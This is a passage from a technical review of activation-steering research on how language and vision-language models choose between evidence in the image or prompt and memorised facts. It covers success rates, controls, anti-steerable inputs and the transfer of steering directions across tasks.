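In the two-dimensional example with "red" and "blue", steering at strength 2 raised both margins by 4 but flipped only one answer. An average change of 4 could occur with any flip rate from 0 to 100%. It could also come from a few inputs with very large changes, so the full distribution is more informative than the average. Logits have different scales in different models, so raw changes are hard to compare between models.

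Across seven models, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.847 between the average margin at the final layer and how often the model followed the picture. This is weaker evidence for the measure than it seems, because they define the success rate here as the share of cases with a positive margin, so the two quantities partly overlap. The mismatch between InternVL2's logits and its answers also shows that a larger margin need not mean better answers.

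### Controls

A change in the score could come from disturbing the model, from a favourable choice of test cases or from chance. The following controls address these possibilities:

- **Zero strength.** Running the intervention code at strength zero should leave every answer unchanged. In pilot tests by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions lowered accuracy by 2 to 5% before any useful steering could take effect.
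- **Random vectors of equal size.** Li and colleagues clamped their random directions at the same layers and with the same multipliers as the learned one, using three random seeds. Equal multipliers do not guarantee equal changes when clamping, because the size of the change also depends on the activation's original component along the direction. A stricter control would match the size of the actual change.
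- **Held-out objects.** The objects used to compute the vector, choose its settings and test it should all be different, and a test on another kind of fact is stronger still.
- **Paraphrases.** In InternVL2's 26-billion-parameter version, the share of cases favouring the pictured colour fell to 55–57% for questions beginning "Can you tell me" or "Describe", but stayed above 76% for the other phrasings. That difference is several times the gain from steering the smaller model. It may partly reflect the scoring method, since "Can you tell me" invites a reply that starts with "Yes". Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran this check only on unsteered models.
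- **Several seeds.** Li and colleagues relearned their direction with three seeds in five models, and pair accuracy varied by at most 0.12 points (one standard deviation). This shows that the training is stable, but a different sample of pictures could still change the result. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used a single random split.
- **Both directions.** Steering the same cases towards memory as well would expose a vector that merely favours certain answer words.
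- **Intervals.** For InternVL2, approximate 95% intervals are 22 to 47% for the flip rate, 1 to 5% for the damage rate and 0.3 to 6.5 points for the net gain.

The interval for the net gain has to use the paired counts because the same pictures are tested before and after steering. If repairs and damage were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as the one observed would occur about 5% of the time for InternVL2 (16 to 6), 0.6% for Qwen2-VL (11 to 1) and 29% for LLaVA-v1.5 (6 to 2). The evidence of a real gain is therefore strongest for Qwen2-VL, although its net gain is the same as InternVL2's. These calculations do not correct for choosing the best of five layers on the test pictures, so all three results look somewhat more certain than they are.

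### A reporting template

A short table can hold most of the information needed to compare steering results. The right-hand column describes the InternVL2 experiment.

| Item | InternVL2, simple vector |
|---|---|
| Layer, positions and strength | Layer 3, all positions, strength not stated |
| Direction of steering | Towards the image only |
| Source of the vector | 200 other colour cases |
| Test inputs | 293 colour cases, including those already right |
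| Choice of settings | Best of five layers on the test cases |
| Scoring | Share of answers that follow the picture |
| Right before and after | 239 |
| Right before, wrong after | 6 |
| Wrong before, right after | 16 |
| Wrong before and after | 32 |
| Net change, with 95% interval | +3.4 points (0.3 to 6.5) |
| Random vectors, paraphrases, further splits | None reported for steering |

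## Success rates by attribute and by direction of the push

PvP, the method that contrasts "this" and "most" questions, works better on colour than on size, and better at pushing answers towards the image than towards memory. The table gives flip rates from Golovanevsky and colleagues' May 2025 preprint for three models of about 7 billion parameters each. Each rate covers only inputs that the model got wrong before steering.

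| Model | Colour, towards image | Colour, towards memory | Size, towards image | Size, towards memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 89.9% | 57.2% | 66.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% | 56.8% | 85.5% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 45.2% |
| Average | 92.5% | 53.4% | 74.6% | 41.7% |

In the abstract of the published version, Golovanevsky and colleagues report higher average success rates towards the image than in the preprint, 99.3% for colour and 80.8% for size, but give no average towards memory. If the new colour average weights the same three models equally, as the preprint's does, each model's rate must be at least 97.9%. The revision may also have changed the rates towards memory, so a comparison of the two directions should take both figures from the preprint (92.5% against 53.4%).

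Golovanevsky and colleagues attribute the lower rates for size to the task, which requires a model to detect two objects and compare them. The size rates are also easier to reach by chance. The question names two objects and any switch from one to the other counts as a success, so a vector that merely scrambled the model's choice would flip about half the answers. Steering towards the image puts all three models well above 50% on size, but steering towards memory leaves two close to 50% and LLaVA-Next far below it, so the memory rates are weak evidence of control. The 46 to 57% for colour is more convincing, because scrambling would rarely produce the one intended colour.

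### Five attributes, as pictures and as sentences

WhatIfVis covers more kinds of fact. Li and colleagues ran the whole procedure on its pictures and the matching sentences, using six models of up to 9 billion parameters. In the table, "Follows" is the share of cases in which a model set to follow the evidence gave the evidence answer the higher probability. "Ignores" is the share in which a model set to follow memory gave the prior answer the higher probability.

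| Condition | Follows picture | Ignores picture | Pair accuracy, pictures | Follows sentence | Ignores sentence | Pair accuracy, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, written instructions | 45.7% | 68.9% | 14.7% | 73.9% | 69.5% | 43.4% |
| Original model, steering without instructions | 54.7% | 77.6% | 37.7% | 73.7% | 74.7% | 53.3% |
| Fine-tuned model, written instructions | 62.5% | 88.4% | 52.7% | 93.3% | 92.9% | 86.3% |

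With pictures, the learned direction gave a pair accuracy of 33.9 to 45.9%, depending on the model, compared with an average of 5.9% for a random direction. Pair accuracy varied more between models before steering. Qwen2.5-VL 3B gained the most, rising 34.8 points from 6.0%, and Qwen3.5-4B gained the least, rising 14.4 points from 19.5%.

Sentences were easier to control than pictures in every condition. With written instructions, subtraction shows that the original models favoured the evidence in both settings in about 31% of cases, whether the evidence was a picture or a sentence. They favoured memory in both settings in 54% of cases with pictures but only 26% with sentences. A sentence therefore helps mostly when the model would otherwise stay with its memory.

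Steering raised pair accuracy by 23 points for pictures and 10 for sentences, narrowing the gap between them from 28.6 to 15.6 points. Fine-tuning widened the gap to 33.6 points. Under written instructions, the gap in Qwen3.5 grew from 18.0 points at 4 billion parameters to 55.8 at 9 billion. It also grew with model size in the other two families, but two sizes per family are weak evidence of a trend.

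The averages hide large differences between attributes. These are the pair accuracies of the original models with written instructions:

| Attribute | Examples in WhatIfVis | Pictures | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 282 | 32.8% | 49.1% |
| Spatial-temporal | 1,537 | 20.8% | 50.0% |
| Size | 773 | about 17% | about 28% |
| Count | 390 | 2.8% | 60.4% |
| Weight | 67 | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Li and colleagues do not report figures for size. Those given here follow from the overall averages if all five attributes count equally, and they agree with the paper's remark that size falls between colour and count and stays below 25%. The spatial-temporal total includes 1,136 training examples, leaving at most 401 for validation and testing.

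Li and colleagues plot the steering results for each attribute as bars without printed values. They say that the gains follow the same order as the unsteered scores, with colour and spatial-temporal facts ahead of count and weight. The average of 37.7% is therefore a poor estimate for any single attribute. Hypothetical pair accuracies of 65% for colour, 60% for spatial-temporal facts, 40% for size, 15% for count and 8% for weight, for example, would give about the same average.

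### Why count and weight resist

The models seem to keep the relevant part of the picture. In the image reconstructions by Li and colleagues, annotators could read the altered content in 92 to 94% of the 50 pictures for weight. Colour is far easier to control than weight, but its figure was only slightly higher, at 94 to 98%.

Counting errors also seem to come from models answering from memory instead of from the picture. *CounterCount* (2026) describes a test of 16 vision-language models on pairs of synthetic pictures that differ only in the number of some part. The models' accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on altered ones, and most of their wrong answers gave the usual number. People's accuracy stayed near the maximum. Redirecting the models' attention towards the parts to be counted shifted their answers towards the number shown, so the models had at least some of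 the visual information they had failed to use.

Pair accuracy on count is 60.4% when the evidence is a matching sentence, the highest of any attribute, but 2.8% when it is a picture. With either kind of evidence for a five-legged horse, the model has to choose between "five" and "four". It can evidently manage that choice, and the difficulty is getting the number from the picture. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that attributes differ in the model's access to the visual evidence, not in the later decision.

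That conclusion seems slightly at odds with the paper's main claim, that models encode the visual evidence but fail to use it. The two can both be true if the legs are represented in the activations at the image positions but the model has not yet turned them into a number at the answer position. Counting requires attention heads to find every leg and later layers to combine the results, whereas naming a colour does not require this step. A steering vector at the last token can favour the picture's answer over the memorised one only if the picture's answer, here "five", has reached that position.

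Weight is also difficult because pictures show it only indirectly. When a picture shows a pencil outweighing a basketball on a balance scale, the model has to identify the lower pan and infer that the object in it is heavier. But pair accuracy is only 29.2% even when a sentence states the answer. Li and colleagues point to the strength of the prior belief, which would affect both pictures and sentences. The picture sample is also small, with 67 pictures and six models giving 402 attempts, so a 0.5% success rate represents two successes.

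Another possible explanation is that the vector was learned only from spatial-temporal examples and did not transfer to other attributes. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because fine-tuning on the same examples brought colour to nearly 80% without any colour examples but barely changed weight. It could still partly explain the result for count, where fine-tuning helped somewhat. Learning a direction from count examples would be a simple way to test this, but Li and colleagues do not report doing so.

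They also required an immediate answer. *CounterCount* reports that models relied more on the picture when they could reason first, or when the prompt warned that the number might be unusual. Steering combined with a few sentences of reasoning might therefore do better on count than steering alone. *text steers vision*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports gains on counting and spatial tasks from vectors computed on text. In those tasks the picture does not conflict with memory, so the gains suggest that steering can improve counting but are little evidence that it can change which of the two a model relies on.

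### Capitals, medallists and deprecated code

Steering rates are much lower in the broadest comparison of text conflicts by subject. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tested Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three kinds of knowledge. For national capitals and Olympic gold medallists, the prompt states a false answer before asking the question. For Python code, the procedure has an extra step:

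1. Ask the model to solve a programming problem and record the functions and operators it uses.
2. Ask again, with a statement that one of these no longer exists or has a replacement.
3. Count the new program as following memory if it still uses the old function or operator, and as following the prompt if it avoids it. For a replaced function, following the prompt also requires using the new one.

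Bae and colleagues compute the steering vector by subtracting the mean activation for regular prompts from the mean for prompts with a conflicting statement, then projecting the result onto a linear classifier's direction. They add the vector at one layer to steer towards memory and subtract it to steer towards the prompt. Their success rate is the share of answers that switch to the target source, among cases that did not already follow it. The figures are for the 1-, 3- and 8-billion-parameter models, in that order.

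| Task | Towards memory | Towards the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| National capitals | 6%, 21%, 20% | 2%, 24%, 1% |
| Olympic gold medallists | 0%, 1%, 4% | no cases, 20%, 24% |
| Code, HumanEvalPlus problems | 31%, 32%, 26% | 16%, 17%, 11% |
| Code, MBPPPlus problems | 0%, 41%, 20% | 24%, 6%, 6% |
| Code, with a vector from the factual questions | 4%, 10%, 25% | 2%, 1%, 9% |

The entry "no cases" arises because the smallest model followed the prompt on every question about medallists, which left nothing to flip.

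Some of the higher rates are based on very few answers. The counts given here are approximate, calculated from the 100 conflict prompts in each experiment and the overall rate that Bae and colleagues give for each row. The 41% for MBPPPlus is 7 of 17 programs. The 20% for capitals in the 8-billion-parameter model is one of five answers, compared with one of about 96 in the other direction. Differences of 10 or 20 points between models therefore mean little here.

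The abstract reports an improvement of up to 12.6% over a random baseline, but the results table has no random baseline. In the table, 12.6% is the largest model's overall success rate when a vector from the factual questions steers code. Other overall rates in the table are higher, up to 23.1% for capitals in the 3-billion-parameter model. The transfer from questions to code is still interesting because a question about capitals does not resemble a Python function, though its overall success rate was about 3% in the two smaller models.

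The choice of contrast may explain much of the weakness. The two sets of prompts differ in whether they contain a conflicting statement, not in which source the model followed, so the vector could mainly represent the presence of such a statement. Steering at only one layer may also contribute.

The measure of success on code checks only for the function's name, so a successful flip may not produce a useful program. Without steering, the 8-billion-parameter model used only the replacement function in about 26% of cases, and nearly half of those programs failed their tests.

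### Which direction is easier

In PvP, steering flips more answers towards the image than away from it. WhatIfVis seems to show the opposite, since its models follow the image in 54.7% of cases when steered towards it and ignore it in 77.6% when steered away from it. The results differ partly because PvP reports flip rates on selected inputs, while WhatIfVis reports the share of all cases that end up on the intended side, including those that were there before steering.

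Converting the WhatIfVis figures into approximate flip rates requires a guess about the starting point, because Li and colleagues do not report how often the picture's answer is ahead with neither steering nor an instruction. It is ahead in 54.7% of cases with steering towards the image and in 22.4% with steering towards memory. The table shows how much the flip rates depend on the guess. The rates are net, so they don't show how many answers moved the wrong way.

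| Picture's answer ahead before steering | Implied flip rate towards image | Implied flip rate towards memory |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 33% | 32% | 32% |
| 38% | 26% | 42% |
| 50% | 9% | 55% |

The 38% row is perhaps the best guess, because 38% is the average over the two written instructions. If it is right, each push moved about 16% of all cases, but the push towards memory has the higher flip rate because it had fewer cases to flip. A starting share 5 points lower would make the two directions equal, so the WhatIfVis averages don't show which direction is easier.

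The mix of attributes matters too. PvP covers colour and size, where the unsteered models in WhatIfVis also tend to follow the picture. On spatial-temporal facts, count and weight, they tend to answer from memory. Count and weight make up only 15% of the examples but get two-fifths of the weighting in the average. If steered models followed the picture in 20% of count and weight cases, they would have to follow it in an average of 78% of cases across the other attributes to reach the reported 54.7%.

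The two datasets look compatible on colour alone. The accuracies that Golovanevsky and colleagues report for "this" and "most" questions imply an unsteered pair accuracy between 20 and 47%, depending on the model, and the WhatIfVis average of 32.8% is within that range. Li and colleagues do not report a comparison of steering by direction for colour alone.

A third explanation is that steering can flip a larger share of cases when it pushes towards the source the model already follows most often, even if the vector is equally strong both ways. Suppose ten cases have margins, evidence minus prior, of −2, −1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The model follows the evidence in eight of them. A push of 3.5 towards the evidence flips both remaining cases (100%). The same push towards the prior flips only the cases at 1, 2 and 3, or three of eight (38%). The rates differ because both cases that follow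 the prior are close to the boundary, while many of those that follow the evidence are far from it.

PvP fits this pattern regardless of which questions Golovanevsky and colleagues counted. In every model, a minority of the colour answers were available to flip towards the image and a majority were available to flip towards memory. The pattern holds less well across models. On size questions, Qwen2-VL favoured the image most strongly, so it should have been the hardest to steer towards memory, but it had the highest success rate in that direction.

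The results on text give more support to the idea that steering works better towards the source a model already favours. Bae and colleagues' unsteered models mostly relied on memory for code, and in the two larger models steering towards memory had the higher flip rate. Both patterns reverse for medallists. Bae and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that well-known facts have robust representations that are easier to steer towards. On NQSwap, Llama-3 8B favoured the supplied text before steering, and the SAE method of Zhao and colleagues gained more towards the text (35 points) than towards memory (21).

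Ortu and colleagues provide a counterexample. Pushing LLaVA-NeXT's answers toward the picture was harder than pushing them toward memory, even though the model already followed the picture in 73% of their implausible scenes. Rescaling attention heads switched a net 64% of the picture-based answers to memory-based ones, but only 41% of the memory-based answers to picture-based ones. Weakening attention to the image may be easier than strengthening it.

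How easily answers can be pushed in one direction thus seems to depend on the starting balance and the method, and probably on the kind of fact. Farahani and colleagues needed a larger steering strength to restore answers from memory, and such answers depend on only a few attention heads. These findings also suggest a real asymmetry in some models. To separate these influences, a study would have to steer the same unfiltered cases in both directions with changes of equal size and report the margins before steering.

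### Facts with and without steering data

The table lists the kinds of fact for which steering results exist. Ranges run across models, and the PvP figures are from the preprint.

| Kind of fact | Evidence | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | picture | Golovanevsky and colleagues | flips 90–94% towards image, 46–57% towards memory |
| Relative size | picture | Golovanevsky and colleagues | flips 67–86% towards image, 28–52% towards memory |
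| Surroundings and other spatial-temporal facts | picture or sentence | Li and colleagues | among the larger gains, no separate figure |
| Number of parts | picture or sentence | Li and colleagues | among the smaller gains, no separate figure |
| Relative weight | picture or sentence | Li and colleagues | among the smaller gains, no separate figure |
| Implausible scenes | picture | Ortu and colleagues | memory answers go from 27% to 74% or 16% in LLaVA-NeXT |
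| National capitals | text | Bae and colleagues | flips 6–21% towards memory, 1–24% towards prompt |
| Olympic medallists | text | Bae and colleagues | flips 0–4% towards memory, 20–24% towards prompt |
| Python functions and operators | text | Bae and colleagues | flips 0–41% towards memory, 6–24% towards prompt |
| Mixed Wikipedia facts | text | Minder and colleagues | pair accuracy 73% in the original instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B |
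| Mixed search questions | text | Zhao and colleagues | target answer in 48% (memory) and 78% (text) in Llama-3 8B |
| Mixed facts about people and places | text | Farahani and colleagues | true answer restored in 25–74% |

None of these studies reports a steering rate for pictures when the fact is a calendar date, the identity of a person or landmark, a measured quantity such as a height or price, or written text in the picture, such as a label that contradicts the product. The count results cover small numbers of visible parts, and the weight results cover only a choice between two objects, so neither gives a rate for measured quantities. MMKC-Bench already has test cases for some of these facts, including false birth years and mislabelled landmarks, but Jia and colleagues used it on models without steering.

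The results for text have fewer gaps, but these are harder to see because the published steering results pool different kinds of questions. The mixed collections may well include questions about dates and amounts, but their success rates aren't reported separately. Among questions about people's identities, only those about medallists have a separate success rate. On these, steering moved the largest of the three models towards memory in about 3 of 78 cases.

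## Inputs and tasks on which steering fails

A steering vector can improve the average result on a test set while moving many individual inputs the wrong way. Suppose steering towards the evidence raises the margin by 3 on six conflict cases and lowers it by 1.5 on four others. The average change is +1.2, but 40% of the cases are anti-steerable, meaning the vector moved them opposite to the intended direction.

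Flip rates and damage rates miss many anti-steerable inputs. If steering lowers the margin from 6 to 4.5, the model still gives the evidence answer, so the case counts as undamaged. Steering spoiled six of InternVL2's right answers, but the number of anti-steerable inputs could have been much larger.

### Measuring steering input by input

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to analyse this variation at the level of single inputs. Their 40 datasets mostly contain multiple-choice questions about a model's personality, opinions and attitudes, so the results concern steering in general rather than source choice. For each dataset, they did the following:

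1. Take a question with options A and B, and append the letter of the answer that shows the target behaviour to one copy and the other letter to a second copy.
2. Subtract the second activation at the letter from the first, and average over the training questions.
3. Add the vector to new questions at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and record the logit of the target letter minus that of the other letter.
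4. Fit a straight line to these values. Its slope is the steerability, and an input with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

In tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, almost half of the inputs in several datasets were anti-steerable, meaning that steering had the opposite of its intended effect. In some datasets, the inputs split into two clusters, one of which was anti-steerable.

Part of the cause was a bias towards particular answer tokens. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the target behaviour, so the vector should not have favoured A or B. But some datasets were still easier to steer when the target answer was A and others when it was B, and "Yes" was generally easier than "No". Balancing the training data removes a constant preference for one letter from the vector, but it cannot make the model respond to the vector equally strongly whichever letter is the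 target. The same problem could affect source choice. For example, a vector might work on size questions only when the larger object comes first, and a flip rate pooled across both orders would not show this.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would help. They computed vectors for 36 of these behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer letter. Every type had a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. About a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Vectors computed from different prompt types for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07 (1 means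 the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts barely responded to steering at normal strengths. Raising the strength to 8 moved nearly all of them, but the text often became incoherent or drifted off topic.

### Why averaging can give a poor direction

Three small vectors show the problem. Each is the difference between two activations for one training example and has length 5.

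| | Agreeing set | Disagreeing set |
|---|---|---|
| Individual differences | (4, 3), (4, −3), (5, 0) | (4, 3), (4, −3), (−5, 0) |
| Average, used as the steering vector | (4.33, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cosine similarity to the average | 0.8, 0.8, 1 | 0.8, 0.8, −1 |
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.87 | 0.2 |
| Mean length divided by length of average | 1.15 | 5 |

In the disagreeing set, the differences largely cancel, leaving a short vector that points exactly opposite to the direction required for the third example. Multiplying it by 4.33 would restore its length but push the third example further in the wrong direction.

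A mean steering vector always points the right way on average over the examples that produced it, even if it pushes many of them in the wrong direction. This is because, for any set of differences Δ_i with mean v, the average of v · Δ_i is v · v, which is never negative.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends the study, tests two predictors of success. The first is directional agreement, the mean cosine similarity in the table. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. The ratio in the last row was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least. If all the differences have the same length, the mean cosine similarity is 1 divided by this ratio, or roughly 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least.

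The second predictor is how well the two classes of activation separate along the steering vector. Braun projects every activation onto the vector and computes

d' = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((var₊ + var₋)/2)

where the plus and minus signs stand for activations with and without the target behaviour. If the two means are 2 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 0.5, d' is 4 and the classes hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d' is 1, and a random positive example would score above a random negative one only about 76% of the time, assuming bell-shaped distributions. Higher d' also went with better steering.

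Separation along the steering vector itself matters. Braun found that a classifier could fully separate the two classes even in a dataset on which steering worked badly. This is unsurprising, because the model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and a classifier can nearly always separate 1,000 training examples in that many.

High directional agreement does not guarantee better steering, which is a particular problem for source choice. Prompts with an instruction gave very high agreement, and ten pairs were enough for a stable vector in most datasets, yet these vectors steered no better than the others. This is probably because every pair contained the same change of wording, which pulls all the differences in one direction. PvP's question pairs have the same confound, so high agreement among their differences would be weak evidence that the vector captures source choice. Collecting more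 examples would not help, because about 150 were enough to fix the direction in most of Braun's datasets, and more would only measure a bad direction more precisely.

### Authority as a test of what the model uses

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) describe a different failure, in which a vector works on one task but not on another. They vary how strongly a prompt asserts a false claim, which they call its authority. A high-authority prompt states that the grass is "definitely purple", while a low-authority one mentions an unverified rumour that it is purple. The model must then complete "The grass is" with one of twelve colours.

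The steering vector is the mean last-token activation under high authority minus the mean under low authority, computed on prompts in which the text and the model's memory agree. Because these prompts contain no conflict, the vector cannot simply encode that a conflict exists. It is then applied to prompts in which the text and the model's memory conflict.

In Qwen2.5-7B, adding four times the vector at one late layer made the model follow the text on 76% of low-authority prompts, up from 14%. Subtracting three times the vector reduced the share for high-authority prompts from 90% to 6%. A random vector of equal length had a smaller effect. The colour named in the text gained more than any of the other eleven colours on 76% of examples, so the vector did not merely boost one colour word.

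By the usual standards this is a successful steering vector, but its success does not show that the unsteered model uses the direction, because the added vector may be far larger than anything that occurs naturally. Shih and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they swapped values along the direction between matched prompts, the same operation that Minder and colleagues used to train their direction. They replaced the low-authority run's component along the direction with the high-authority run's and left everything else unchanged. They repeated the swap at eight layers, did the same in reverse, and added the two resulting changes in how often the model followed the text. They then divided this sum by the original gap between high and low authority to get their version of gap closure.

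Gap closure on the colour task was 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, compared with almost zero for random directions. The measure adds the changes from swapping each way, so a perfect score would be 200%, and the average swap in Qwen closed about a third of the gap. This is good evidence that the direction contributes to the choice, but most of the effect of authority must depend on other directions or other pathways in the model.

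Using four directions per layer instead of one made the effect larger but no more specific to authority. The average swap on new colour facts covered 84% of the gap, up from 33%, but directions computed from shuffled authority labels did at least as well in 66 of 99 attempts. A set of directions can evidently change source choice without representing authority in particular.

### Moving a direction to another task

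To test transfer, Shih and colleagues built a second task about what objects are made of, which shares no answers with the colour task. In each row of the table, the swapped values come from the task being tested, and only the direction changes. All figures are for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task tested | Direction learned on | Gap closure (maximum 200%) |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | materials | 57% |
| Materials | colours | 9% |
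| Colours | colours | 74% |
| Colours | materials | 21% |

The colour direction did barely better on materials than the best control direction, which closed 4% of the gap. The material direction had more effect on colours, about 20 points above its best control. The two tasks used different prompts to estimate their directions, which may explain some of the loss of effect.

Values transferred much better than directions. When the researchers kept the material direction but inserted values measured on colour prompts, they closed 68% of the gap, compared with 8% when they broke the link between values and authority. Average high or low values worked about as well as values from individual prompts. The transferred values thus seem to carry little more than a "high" or "low" setting, and each task needs its own direction to apply it.

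A third experiment used facts about states and countries. A direction learned on one of these domains distinguished high from low authority in the other almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995 to 1. However, swapping values along it at any single layer had an effect on source choice of at most 0.038, while changing the authority itself shifted behaviour by 0.45 to 0.49. This is only limited evidence against transfer, because single-layer swaps also had smaller effects than eight-layer swaps on the colour task, and Shih and colleagues did not try eight-layer swaps on states and countries.

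These experiments distinguish whether a property is readable, steerable, or used by the unedited model. A property is readable if a classifier can detect it in the activations, and steerable if pushing the activations along its direction changes the answer. The unedited model uses that direction only if its naturally occurring values affect the answer, which neither readability nor steerability guarantees.

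Statements of confidence are an example of the second gap. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" altered Qwen's choices by only about 0.01, but authority vectors learned from other wordings still shifted its answers on those prompts. That may be fine for someone who only wants control, but it is risky to assume that such a vector captures the model's own mechanism and will therefore work elsewhere.

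Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found a similar gap on simple word tasks. When they kept the task but reassigned its output labels, the unedited models followed the new assignment, but the steering vector's effect did not reverse to match. In Qwen, three vectors for other tasks, scaled to the same length, had larger effects (0.61 to 0.67) than the correct vector (0.54). A random vector had an effect of only 0.18, so comparing against random vectors alone would have made the correct vector's effect look specific to its task. In Llama, the correct vector clearly had the largest effect, at 0.82.

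### Evidence that some directions do transfer

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, reach a more optimistic conclusion with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They subtract the mean activation for a question with a false passage from the mean for the question alone, then add the difference to the model's activations to steer it towards answering from memory. On NQSwap, this raised the share of answers that followed memory from 34 to 57% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 33 to 81% in Gemma-2-9B. Steering the other way raised the share that followed the text from 49 to 56% in Llama and from 53 to 65% in Gemma.

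The same direction worked on other collections of factual conflicts. It also improved the models' use of retrieved documents, long conversation histories and written rules.

This conflicts less directly with the material and colour results than it might seem to. Lou and colleagues add a vector whose strength they can choose, while Shih and colleagues insert only values that occur naturally, and a strong enough vector may work even if its direction is only partly right. The two studies also use different contrasts. A vector computed from prompts with and without a passage probably represents something like "there is text here to use", which should help on many tasks that depend on the prompt. In tasks such as following written rules, the model often has no competing answer in memory, so an improvement there is not evidence that the vector controls whether the model relies on the prompt or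 on memory.

Changing a prompt's wording impairs steering less than changing the task. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested vectors for 12 simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital, in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight prompt templates. For the best-performing tasks in base Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by less than 10 points when a vector from one template was applied to another. The largest drop was about 18 points, for English-to-Spanish translation.

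Tan and colleagues also found that vectors that worked under one prompt tended to work under another, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Transfer was somewhat worse when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts. This is a drawback because people usually want to steer a model when it does not already behave as they wish.

### Attention heads that change roles

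Methods that edit attention heads have a related problem. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, removed heads from Gemma-2b while it answered questions about capitals. The model was given either a single sentence stating a false capital or a coherent paragraph supporting it. The table shows how removing each of four heads changed the probability of the false capital. Removing these heads raised that probability the most in the single-sentence condition.

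| Layer and head | Single sentence | Coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads reversed their effect, although the fact and the question were of the same kind. A head's contribution depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream, and a paragraph in the prompt changes what those layers write.

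Edits to several heads can also work against one another. With coherent paragraphs, the target answer had a probability of 0.03 before any edits, 0.12 after editing the best single head, 0.24 after editing the best three and 0.14 after editing the best ten. Li, Chen and Tong therefore edit only heads that help in every type of conflict. They also run the model twice, first without edits, and use the head outputs from that first run to make the edits in the second.

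In vision-language models, the heads may be more stable. Lietzow and colleagues found that most of the heads they identified on recoloured objects reappeared on implausible scenes. But finding the right heads does not ensure that steering works in both directions. When Vankadaru and DuTell amplified the heads that write the image's answer, they recovered that answer in only 12 to 33% of the cases in which the model had answered from memory.

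### Whether familiar facts resist more

Steering at a fixed strength should change a model's answer less often when the model knows the fact well, because that answer should start with a larger lead over the alternatives. The evidence that familiarity predicts resistance to the prompt is mixed. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters on false statements about capitals. In 17 of them, the model kept its memorised answer more often for countries whose names are common in text. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, did not show this pattern, possibly because a model trained on enough text knows even obscure capitals well.

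*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that models followed a contradicting document less often when the fact was popular, but that most still followed it at least 95% of the time at every level of popularity. The exception was Llama, which followed the document 72% of the time for the best-known facts. How often editors changed a fact's entry in the Wikidata database had no significant effect. However, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) identifies changeability as the best predictor of whether a model follows the prompt. Models followed the prompt less often for changeable or disputed facts, and popularity mattered less. The two papers measure changeability differently, which may explain the disagreement.

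Vankadaru and DuTell found that in ten of eleven vision-language models, a stronger prior made the answer less likely to follow the image. But prior strength and image clarity together explained only 3 to 10% of the variation between cases, so they are of little use for predicting a single answer.

All of these results concern unsteered models. Lou and colleagues ran one of the few tests with steering, using NQSwap questions they sorted by difficulty. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards memory raised the share of memory-based answers from 43% to 62% on easy questions and from 12% to 50% on hard ones. The gain was larger on hard questions partly because fewer of those answers already followed memory. As a share of the answers not already following memory, the gains were 34% on easy questions and 43% on hard ones. These results do not yet justify excluding familiar facts from steering or relying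 on it more for obscure ones.

Wording can matter far more than familiarity. Fouilhé and colleagues changed how often a model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points by rephrasing the question. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells before the question raised the share of answers taken from the text from 29% to 93%. Similar filler lowered that share in some other models.

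### Checks before using a vector on a new task

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes using the logit lens to predict whether steering will work before trying it. If the lens can decode the right answer from a middle layer, steering should work there. Across 24 concepts in five models, peak logit-lens accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the steering effect. Nadaf found nearly the opposite. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the logit lens could not find the answer at any layer, while in only three the lens found the answer but steering failed.

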